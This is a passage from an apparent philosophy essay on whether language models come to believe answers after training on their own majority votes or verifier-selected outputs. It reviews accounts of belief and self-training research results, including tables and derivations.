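The phenomenal dispositions are a bigger obstacle. If a language model has no conscious experience, it can't feel surprise, so on Schwitzgebel's full account it would lack part of the pattern even if it reliably said and used A. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a narrower dispositionalism that counts only dispositions to act. The argument that a trained model believes A needs this narrower version or another account that leaves experience out.

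### Belief as the best explanation of behavior

Interpretationism is an account of the latter kind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs and other attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. They stress that this condition does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence, and that very simple creatures could meet it.

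In the example, the hypothesis that the model believes A predicts half of its answers before training, and the hypothesis that it believes B predicts 30%, so neither explains its behavior well. Once the model gives A on 99% of runs, the hypothesis that it believes A predicts almost all of its answers.

Predictability alone is not enough, though. A program that prints "A" in response to any input is perfectly predictable, but we gain nothing by calling it a believer. Wilder makes this point in *do llms have beliefs* when explaining the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the account. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as a roughly rational agent that believes what it should, given its purposes and information. A model's answer of A is therefore weak evidence that it believes A unless that belief also helps explain its other behavior. For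 example, a model that says route A is the shortest of three should also choose that route when planning a delivery.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses a related idea that leaves open whether such beliefs are real. A system has a "quasi-belief" in something if its behavior can be interpreted as that of someone who believes it, whether or not the system really has beliefs. Chalmers argues that the language models people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and he rejects the objection that their behavior is too unstable. Training on majority answers makes a model's answers more stable, so even someone who accepts the objection should find it weaker after such training.

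In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, Goldstein and Levinstein draw on both representationalism and dispositionalism. Their test looks at a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, so a change in how often the model says A would be only part of the evidence they look for.

### Which thing has the belief

The believer is harder to identify with a language model than with a person, because there are several candidates. One is the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces and that thousands of conversations share. Another is a running instance, which can mean either the hardware doing the computation or a single conversation. A third is the persona, the character that the model presents to its user.

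Schwitzgebel's account is about people, so it doesn't settle the choice among these. Chalmers thinks the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware instance. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that this view focuses on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out phenomenology.

Simon Goldstein also assigns beliefs to conversations. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, he suggests that much talk of personas comes from a mistaken attempt to find one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation is roughly its own agent. In *Claude's Right to Die*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) discuss Anthropic's decision to let its model Claude end distressing chats, and argue that Claude's use of this ability could be akin to unintended suicide. Their argument makes sense only if the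 agent that ends the chat ceases to exist with it.

*AI Wellbeing* considers language agents, which are systems built around a language model. In one experiment it discusses, each agent had a written description, a stored stream of memories and a process for considering its goals. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Such an agent offers more behavior to interpret than a model that answers a single question, because it can act on what it has stored.

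The persona is the hardest candidate to assess. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism. On this view, the assistant's belief in A would resemble a belief a novelist gives to a character. Dung and Thormann (2026) attribute mental states to models for simplicity, but leave open whether the states belong to instances, conversations or something else.

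The effect of training depends on whether we attribute beliefs to the weights or to each conversation. If the weights hold the belief, training turns a partial belief in A into a firm one. If each conversation holds its own belief, training changes which beliefs new conversations form. Out of 100 conversations with the untrained model, about 50 settle on A, 30 on B and 20 on C. After training, nearly all new conversations settle on A, but the beliefs in earlier conversations have not changed.

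The claim that "the model" comes to hold an answer is therefore best read as a claim about the weights, since only they persist through training. A dispositionalist can accept that the weights produce behavior only in particular runs. Something can have a disposition that it shows only in suitable circumstances, as a glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf.

### Training on the outcome of a debate

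Some machine-learning researchers describe their results in similar terms. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) say their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), teaches models to "internalize" the process by which a group reaches consensus.

Three copies of the same model first answer a question independently. In a second round, each copy sees the other two responses and writes an updated one. The most common answer in that round becomes the pseudo-label, which the method uses in place of an answer key. Responses that end in that answer form the majority group, and all others form the minority group.

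The pseudo-labels are often poor. One debate asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. Two copies of the untrained model answered 48 miles and outvoted the third, which had correctly answered 300. With Qwen-2B, the smallest model, no two answers agreed in the final round on 45.6% of the GSM8K word problems, so the label was chosen from them at random. In a sample of 742 problems from several models and tests, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority responses.

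Samanta and colleagues compared four ways of training on these groups. Imitation fine-tunes the model on majority responses only. GRPO samples new responses and rewards those that match the debate's answer. DPO trains on pairs of one majority and one minority response. KTO, a related form of preference training, uses both groups without pairing them.

The experiments used four models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters, with 1,500 training questions and 500 separate test questions from each of three mathematics datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each model answering alone, without debate. Results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

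| Model | Test | Before | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen-2B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-2B | MathQA | 5.0 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3B | MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3B | GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3B | MathQA | 23.9 | 23.4 | 30.1 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
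| Phi-4B | MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Phi-4B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-4B | MathQA | 34.9 | 34.0 | 45.5 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Llama-8B | MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-8B | MathQA | 29.7 | 30.8 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 51.2 |

Imitating the majority lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average over the 12 rows, mostly because of one large fall for Llama-8B on GSM8K. GRPO raised accuracy by 5.9 points on average, KTO by 11.5 and DPO by 13.9. The exception was Phi-4B, which preference training improved only on GSM8K.

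Imitation did work well for Huang and colleagues, but their model was far larger, and they took 32 samples per question, so a majority was harder to reach by chance. The two methods compared in MACA also differed in their training data, not just their objectives. Imitation trained each copy on its own majority responses, while preference training pooled the responses of all three.

The models seem to have learned much of what was useful from the minority responses. During preference training, the scores of these responses fell sharply, while those of majority responses stayed fairly steady or rose slightly, so the models mainly learned what to avoid. That is compatible with coming to believe an answer, because settling on A includes giving up B and C. But responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer also counted as minority responses, so the models were learning to avoid unfinished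 responses too.

The debate itself seems to have helped. In a separate comparison on MATH and GSM8K, applying DPO to a vote taken before any discussion raised single-answer accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across the four models, compared with 13.3 points when DPO was applied to the debate's outcome.

Correct labels gave no clear advantage over the debate's own labels. With DPO, the debate's labels led to higher single-answer accuracy in six of eight comparisons, even though many of those labels were wrong. One explanation is that the errors were too scattered for the model to learn any particular mistake. Another is that training on either kind of label rewards something besides the right answer, such as finishing on time.

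### How much of the gain came from the length limit

Samanta and colleagues limited each response in MACA to 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words, to save computation. On MATH, the limit cut off 82.8% of the untrained Qwen-2B's responses. A model could therefore score much higher by learning to write less, without getting better at mathematics.

The low starting scores support this suspicion. Before training, Qwen-2B scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 0.4% on GPQA, which has four. Random guessing would give 20% and 25%, so the scoring program must have been unable to read an answer in most responses. The abstract cites a gain of 16.3 points on GPQA as evidence of generalization to new subjects, but the model still scored only 16.7%, which is below chance. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model reached 63.4%. About 38 of the 60 points gained came from putting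 answers in the required format, and about 21 remained after accounting for format.

Samanta and colleagues also tested some models with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no response reached. These tests used full numerical precision, while the main experiments used compressed models, but compression made little difference to the gains. The vote share in the last column is an average over 500 questions, with 20 samples per question.

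| Model and test | Accuracy with 256 tokens, before → after | Accuracy with 2,048 tokens, before → after | Vote share with 2,048 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.1% → 60.9% | 49.5% → 68.5% |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 48.2% → 54.4% | 50.4% → 57.2% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 50.8% → 75.5% | 51.4% → 76.4% |

The 256-token limit lowered the starting scores, but two of the three gains were almost as large without it. The third, on MATH, shrank from 15.2 points to 6.2. The untrained Qwen-2B with enough tokens also did far better on MATH than the trained one limited to 256.

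Results with a 512-token limit were similarly mixed for models trained on all three datasets. Qwen-2B still gained 24.6 points on GSM8K and 15.6 on MATH. Llama-3B's gain on MATH fell from 21.2 points with the shorter limit to 6.4, and its 10.8-point gain on GSM8K disappeared.

The paper estimates that 69% to 100% of the improvement on each test came from better reasoning rather than from finishing more responses. For Qwen-2B on MATH, it attributes none of the 12.2-point gain to finishing more responses. That is hard to reconcile with the 512-token test, in which doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 32.8%. The runs without an effective limit are better evidence and show real improvement, but they cover only two models and exclude Llama-8B, which had the largest average gain from DPO.

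The vote shares fit the dispositional account well. Before this training, the models, given enough space, gave their most common answer on about half of their runs, much like the model in the running example. Training raised this share to between 57% and 76%. Their answers varied less, but on many questions the models would still be in-between believers.

The test questions were not in the training data, so no debate had reached a conclusion about them that the models could have adopted. The models carried over a better way of reaching answers, which matches the paper's description of internalizing a process. MACA's accuracy tests did not check whether a model had come to believe a particular conclusion. That would require rewording a question that the copies had debated, asking it again, and checking whether the model also used the answer elsewhere.

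### Answering without the intermediate steps

MACA's models still reason in writing before they answer. People often don't need to repeat the reasoning behind something they believe, so a stricter test is whether a model can answer without it. Yu, Xu and colleagues tried to train this ability in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). In psychology, System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking and System 1 is fast, automatic thinking. The researchers ran a slow procedure on unlabeled questions, selected answers by agreement between outputs, removed the intermediate text and fine-tuned the model to give the final output directly.

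For three procedures, training was able to build much of the benefit into the model's direct answers. In the first, the model rephrases a question before answering it. In the second, it rewrites the prompt to remove biased or irrelevant material before answering. In the third, it splits the evaluation of a response into separate criteria, judges the response on each and merges the results.

It failed for step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, likely because the written steps do part of the computation in arithmetic. In the restaurant problem, a model can write that the food costs $90, use that figure to get a tip of $18, and add the two to get $108. Each step uses earlier results, which the text stores. Without the text, the network has to do all of this internally before it writes the answer. Rephrasing a question or ignoring a misleading remark doesn't require a chain of results like this.

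Huang and colleagues' training also improved answers given without written reasoning, but these stayed far less accurate than answers that included it.

The case for belief is therefore stronger for questions in the training data than for new ones. A model can learn that this particular meal costs $108 and give the total at once, like a diner who has already worked out the bill. For a different meal, it must calculate the total, like a diner who could work out the bill in a minute but does not yet have a belief about what it comes to.

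## The view that the model held the answer already

After PaLM-540B trained on its own majority answers, its single answers to grade-school math problems were almost as accurate as its votes had been before training. This suggests that training did something more modest than give the model new beliefs. The model already favored those answers before this training, and anyone could have found them by drawing a few dozen samples. Training only reduced the number of samples needed. On this view, the model in the running example held A all along.

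### Hidden knowledge

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed this view mathematically in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They asked why a model's accuracy often improves when it trains only on its own output. Such training can't give the model information about the world that its weights lacked, because processing data cannot add information about where the data came from (the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory). One explanation is that models contain "hidden knowledge", which is in the weights but hard to get out. If so, self-training saves computation and adds no information.

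A person who has never counted the windows in their home can usually count them from memory. They need no new information, but they still have to count. A statistical estimate can also improve without new labels. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) prove in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* that repeated self-training in linear regression can first remove noise from an estimate and later remove the signal too.

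A language model's hidden knowledge is hard to extract partly because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the model starts with X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. After X, two continuations are equally likely, and after Y only one is possible. The three responses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the most probable one starts with Y. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks the most probable token at each step and so starts with X. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt.

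### Sharpening by sampling or by training

Sharpening, in this framework, means moving a model toward responses with a high "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response:

r_self(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Voting fits the framework too. Its self-reward is the total probability of all responses that share y's final answer, which the vote share estimates.

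These two self-rewards can favor different answers. Suppose, in the running example, ten lines of reasoning lead to A, each with probability 0.05, while two lead to B, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A is the most probable answer, but the most probable response ends in B. Rewarding the majority vote would therefore sharpen the model toward A, while rewarding log-probability would sharpen it toward B.

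A developer can sharpen a model each time someone uses it by sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest self-reward, or can sharpen it once by fine-tuning it on responses selected this way. Huang, Block and colleagues say that fine-tuning "amortizes" the computation needed for sampling.

Either way, the best response has to turn up among the samples. Let y*(x) be the most probable response to question x. The expected number of samples until it first appears is 1/π(y* | x), and the average of this number over questions is the coverage coefficient:

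C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π(y*(x) | x) ]

If the best response always has a probability of 0.2, the coefficient is 5. For long responses it can be enormous, since even the most probable sequence of several hundred tokens may have a tiny probability. The paper therefore also gives versions of its results in which any response with nearly the highest log-probability counts as best.

The main guarantee covers fine-tuning on the most probable of N responses to each of n questions. If N = N* · log(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 − ρ the trained model π̂ satisfies

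P_x[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ (1/δ) · log(|Π|/ρ) / n + C_cov / N*

The left side is the fraction of questions on which the trained model gives the best response with probability at most 1 − δ. On the right, Π is the set of models that training could produce, and ≲ means that the bound leaves out a constant factor. The first term shrinks with more training questions, and the second with more samples per question. The guarantee assumes that some model in Π exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected responses.

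Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities needs more samples as the coverage coefficient grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can do better when the set of models has a helpful structure.

The guarantee is only that the trained model will usually give y*, the response that the original model rated highest. That response may be wrong, so any gain in accuracy depends on whether the self-reward tracks correctness, which is an empirical question.

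To test this, the researchers ran seven models on six sets of questions. Correct responses tended to be more probable than incorrect ones in every case they examined. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples always beat taking one sample at random, but did not always beat greedy decoding. In some cases it favored short responses, which tend to be more probable but leave less room for reasoning.

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and test that the researchers tried, by between 1.8% and 19.2% relative to the untrained model's greedy answers. These figures are probably high, because the researchers trained only where selection had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

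This kind of training removes the need to run many samples side by side, but not the need for a long chain of reasoning. Huang, Block and colleagues cite work showing that training cannot in general remove the need for such reasoning. This is consistent with the failed attempt to make a model solve GSM8K problems without writing out the steps.

### Getting the improvement without training

If the better answers are already in the model, a better way of sampling should bring them out with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample from a "power distribution", in which each response's probability is raised to a power α and rescaled:

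π_α(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^α

If each answer in the running example had only one line of reasoning, α = 4 would change the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Karan and Du report that, with their method, base models reasoned about as well in a single attempt as models trained with reinforcement learning. *Scalable Power Sampling*, a follow-up from January 2026, concludes that the abilities credited to reinforcement learning are "largely latent within the base model".

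In a later test, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found smaller and less consistent gains. It also found that the existing methods do not really sample from the power distribution. With realistic compute, they mostly pick out probable responses. The researchers also trained models to match the power distribution directly. The table gives single-answer accuracy, with α = 4 for the trained models and a matching temperature of 0.25 for low-temperature sampling.

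| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Best of several by average log-probability | Trained toward the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH-500 | 39.0% | 63.1% | 67.2% | training failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, GPQA Diamond | 28.6% | 31.4% | 32.2% | training failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, GPQA Diamond | 35.9% | 35.1% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
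| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 38.9% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.7% | 29.2% |

The first row is good evidence that a model can contain much better answers than its ordinary samples suggest. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy by 24 points without changing any weights. But sharpening did little on GPQA Diamond for the base model and Phi, which scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. They apparently had little hidden knowledge of those questions to bring out.

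Training failed on the Qwen base model, which collapsed toward very short responses because short sequences tend to have higher probabilities. The model's most probable responses were therefore useless as answers. Milder sharpening, with α = 1.5, increased the share of problems that the Instruct model solved at least once in many attempts, perhaps because it brought up good lines of reasoning that ordinary sampling rarely produced.

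Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reach answers it could not sample before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes to settle this by giving the original and trained models the same large number of attempts and checking whether the trained model solves problems the original could not. It cites evidence that models trained in the standard way often fail this test, but argues that models trained on a suitable curriculum of problems can pass it.

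### What repeated voting does to the odds

Sharpening toward a voted answer has a simple mathematical form. Suppose each round of training looks for the model π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where π_k is the model at the start of the round, r(y) is 1 if a response gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π_k. The best possible solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales:

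π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z_k

Here Z_k is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. If p_k is the total probability of the majority answer, then

p_{k+1} = p_k · e^(1/β) / [ p_k · e^(1/β) + (1 − p_k) ]

Dividing p_{k+1} by 1 − p_{k+1} removes the denominator:

p_{k+1} / (1 − p_{k+1}) = e^(1/β) · p_k / (1 − p_k)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. In the running example, A starts with even odds, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over three rounds, whether or not A is true.

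The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for revising odds based on evidence. Each round changes the odds as much as testimony for A from a new, independent witness who was 2.72 times as likely to give it if A was true as if A was false. But the testimony actually comes from the same witness in every round.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove what happens if this continues. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplies the correct answers.) Their theorem makes two assumptions about training on a question:

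- Majority stability: every round's vote selects the same answer as the first.
- Effective learning: every update raises the probability of that answer.

According to the theorem, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, and the probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically. In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the majority answer, in the same proportions to one another as before training. This is the filtered distribution q, the target of fine-tuning when a vote selects the responses.

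The second assumption needs strengthening, because a probability could keep rising, from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.575 and so on, without ever passing 0.6. In the proof, He and colleagues assume that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal solution. The rate they state, e^(−1/β), applies only if every update covers the whole distance. With β = 1, the probability of the other answers would then eventually fall to about 37% of its previous value each round. If each update covered half the distance, it would fall to about 68%.

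The result also depends on measuring the penalty from the current model. If it were always measured from the original model, the ideal solution with β = 1 would give A a probability of 0.73, and further rounds would not raise it. The claim about proportions holds only if the updates follow the ideal formula, because the proof tracks only the total probability of the majority answer.

Majority stability is the assumption that matters more to the question of what the model already held. It is safe with many samples, because the most probable answer wins the vote and training makes that answer more probable still. With the eight samples that He and colleagues normally use, A would win the first vote in the running example only about 68% of the time and B about 23%, if ties are settled by chance. If B won, one ideal step with β = 1 would raise its probability to 0.54, against 0.33 for A, and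 later votes would tend to favor B. Real updates are smaller, so a single unlucky vote matters less, but early luck could still decide which answer training strengthens.

To check both assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed. On one problem, its share of the vote rose from 6.6% at the first step to 99.0% at the fiftieth. The theorem covers one question at a time. In the paper's experiments on thousands of questions, accuracy rose and later fell.

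### When a verifier does the selecting

If a verifier accepts only B, the same formula applies, and B's responses earn the reward. The table compares the two selectors with β = 1.

| Round | Vote: A | Vote: B | Vote: C | Verifier: A | Verifier: B | Verifier: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
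| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The verifier reverses the model's preference in the first round. *SPOT* (2026), a paper on distillation, states that any such reversal requires a reward advantage, here 1/β, greater than the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The logarithm of 0.5/0.3 is 0.51, so one round is enough with β = 1, while β = 4 would require three.

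The untrained model's preference for A is small compared with the effect of training. A's log-odds start at 0 and B's at −0.85, and each round adds 1 to the log-odds of the selected answer. The preference decides the outcome when a vote selects the answer, but a verifier that selects B can cancel it in one round.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that when an imperfect verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For the verifier that always accepts B but also accepts A one time in ten, this factor is 14, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 6:1. If a verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. The rule assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is doubtful if the verifier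 is another copy of the same model.

Even with a perfect verifier, the reasoning comes from the model, which takes its two routes to B in a 2 to 1 ratio. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a plain accept-or-reject reward does nothing to preserve this ratio, because a model that uses only one route gets the same reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model favors the filtered distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent it.

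In that case, training with a weak penalty can push the model toward a few of the accepted outputs. In Dymetman's toy example, nine outputs were acceptable, and with β = 0.1 the trained model gave the same one 97% of the time. The model can therefore lose correct lines of reasoning that it had before training.

### What comes from outside the model

How much the model must change to match the filtered distribution is measured by that distribution's KL divergence from the original one. This equals log₂(1/Z) bits, because filtering divides the probability of every accepted response by the pass rate Z. The divergence is 1.74 bits for a verifier that accepts only B and 1 bit for a vote that selects A.

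These figures measure how far the model has to move, but only some of that movement reflects new information about the question. Someone who knows the untrained model's answer probabilities exactly can predict that a large vote will choose A, so they learn nothing from the result. They cannot predict in the same way that an answer key will list B. If they had taken the model's probabilities at face value, learning that B is correct would give them 1.74 bits of information. A rejection of A would also be informative, since it would leave B at 0.6 and C at 0.4.

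A vote summarizes the model's own distribution over answers, with some sampling noise. The only outside contribution is the developer's assumption that common answers tend to be correct. He et al. similarly distinguish "intrinsic" rewards, which come from the model's own probabilities or agreement, from "external" rewards, which come from checks such as running a program or verifying a proof. They argue that intrinsic rewards can't take a model beyond its existing knowledge.

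A trained model may not show whether it learned an answer from a verifier or a vote. If the answer key and the vote both gave A, the two methods would have the same training target and could produce identical weights. No test could then tell the two models apart, even though one learned its answer from outside information and the other from its own earlier tendencies.

The claim that the model already held the answer is therefore more plausible for voting than for verification. When a verifier selects B, the model could already produce the reasoning that leads to B, but its answer frequencies did not indicate that B was right.

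### Whether the model held A, B or all three

The model gave A half the time and B 30% of the time. If giving A that often means the model already held A, whether it also held B depends on what "held" means.

If a model counts as holding every answer to which it gives a probability above zero, then it already held A, B and C, although they contradict one another. Language models normally give every possible sequence of tokens such a probability, so the model also held every other answer anyone could write. The claim that it already held A is then true, but we learn nothing about A from it.

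A stricter reading is that the model holds only its most probable answer. That excludes B, but it means belief can depend on tiny differences. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the model would hold A and reject two answers that are almost as probable. On this reading, the model would also have held the MATH-500 answer that started with a share of 6.6%, although it gave other answers more than 90% of the time.

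A model also doesn't always have a single most probable answer, because changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt can change which answer leads. The most probable answer can also differ from the one given by the most probable response. For example, ten lines of reasoning may together make A the most probable answer, even though the most probable single line leads to B. A defender of the view could use one measure throughout, but would have to explain why it captures what the model believes. The Qwen base model's collapse into very short responses counts against using the probability of whole responses.

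If answer frequencies measure confidence, belief might instead come in degrees, so that the model believed A to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.3. The model could then partly believe both without contradiction, but this gives up much of the claim that it held the answer already. Raising its degree of belief in A from 0.5 to 0.95 is a real change, and when a vote selects the answer, that change happens without new evidence.

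Before counting, the person who could count their windows from memory has all the information they need but no belief about the number. They are only ready to form one. If their count came out at 14 half the time and at 13 or 15 otherwise, we would hardly say they had believed it was 14 all along. The untrained model is likewise better described as ready to arrive at A, and somewhat less ready to arrive at B. The system that included the vote was committed to A before training, and training gave a single run of the model the same commitment.

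The stronger claim could still be true. Huang, Block and colleagues start by observing that models are often better at judging responses than at producing them. Suppose a researcher showed the model, before this training, the reasoning for A and for B side by side, and it chose A almost every time, even on runs where it had first answered B. Its preference for A would then be stronger than the vote showed, and it would be reasonable to say that training had uncovered an opinion. If its choices split in roughly the same proportions as its answers, training would have turned a lead in the vote into an opinion the model did not have before.

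## The view that training leaves a habit of answering, not a belief

A skeptic can accept that training changes a model's answers and still deny that the model believes them. A child who learned the multiplication table as a song may answer "fifty-six" to "seven eights" but have no answer to "eight sevens". We would say the child has a habit of answering, and the skeptic thinks the same of a model trained on its own selected answers. Three arguments for this view concern the reasons behind an answer, how separate votes fit together, and how confidence is measured.

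### Answers without their grounds

If 95 of 100 samples agree, we have some reason to trust the answer. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to groups of language-model agents. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. But on hard questions, a sample from one model often has no more than a one-half chance of being right, so a large margin may show only which answer the model favors. Still, answers with larger vote shares tend to be right more often. A verifier's approval is usually a better reason to trust an answer than any margin.

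Fine-tuning on the selected answers omits these reasons. The training target gives the winner a probability of 1 whether it won by 95 votes to 5 or by 36 to 33 to 31. A user of the original system could see from the count that the second answer had weak support, but a single run of the retrained model gives either answer in the same way. If a verifier approved the answer, the retrained model also gives it without the test results or the proof.

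Reinforcement learning on votes removes the margin more slowly. In the idealized case with β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. After six rounds, the landslide winner's probability has risen from 0.95 to 0.9999 and the narrow winner's from 0.36 to 0.996. The ratio between their odds has not changed, so some information about the margin remains. But the narrow winner now fails to appear only about once in 230 runs and the landslide winner once in 7,700, so detecting the difference would take hundreds of runs.

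The best reply is that people also keep beliefs after forgetting the grounds for them. Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say where they learned it, but few would conclude from this that they merely have a habit of saying "Canberra".

This seems right, but people who forget their reasons usually remember roughly how sure they were, which helps them decide when to change their mind. Someone who half remembers a phone number will give it up if the directory disagrees, while someone who has dialed it for years will suspect a misprint. A model can't make this distinction if it holds answers that narrowly won the vote as firmly as those that won by a wide margin. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how models' confidence responds to evidence in the prompt. Confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was true, but the models responded inconsistently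 to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence. Models can therefore handle evidence poorly even without being trained on their own answers.

The skeptic's argument is weaker when the training data include reasoning, as they do in most of the methods described so far. A model that has learned to explain why the restaurant meal costs $108 still has a reason for its answer, and a better one than the number of samples that agreed on it. The skeptic's argument applies fully to training on final answers alone, or on faulty reasoning that happened to reach the accepted answer.

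### When majorities contradict one another

Suppose we ask a model about the statements P, Q, and "P and Q", and get the following answers in three samples.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when every sample is consistent, the majority can accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". If a developer then holds a separate vote on each question and trains the model on the winning answers, the model is trained on a contradiction that no sample contained.

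*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses this pattern in human groups, which legal scholars had noticed in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges may find the contract valid, and two may find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

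Taking more samples makes the problem worse. If the model produces the three patterns in the table equally often, the result of a vote over three samples is contradictory 22% of the time, since this happens only when each pattern appears once. With 101 samples, the result is contradictory about 99.9% of the time.

Nor is the problem peculiar to majority rule. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

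- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of individual judgments, as long as each individual is rational.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each statement depends only on the individual judgments about that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts each statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

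Ordinary voting over samples meets the first three conditions because it accepts whatever the samples contain, counts them equally and treats each question alike. It must therefore sometimes fail the fourth.

In a later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can have beliefs of its own if it organizes itself to keep its judgments consistent. A skeptic can use this against the voting system as well as the retrained model. If a system settles each question by a separate vote, nothing keeps its judgments consistent, so it is doubtful that the system has any beliefs to pass on to a model trained on its answers. The argument doesn't apply to a sound verifier, because it accepts only true answers, and true answers can't contradict one another.

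One reply is that people contradict themselves too. List and Pettit assume a standard of rationality for individuals that, they say, real people will not often meet. So a few contradictions don't show that a model has no beliefs. But they make it harder to explain the model's behavior by saying that it believes P and believes Q, since someone who believed both would normally accept "P and Q".

A more constructive reply is to ask each sample all three questions and vote on whole sets of answers. The winner is then always a set that some sample gave, so if every sample is consistent, the winner is too. This gives up systematicity, because the result for P now depends on the answers about Q. It also leaves the example tied, since each set has one vote. With 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions there are about a million possible sets, so two samples might seldom give the same one.

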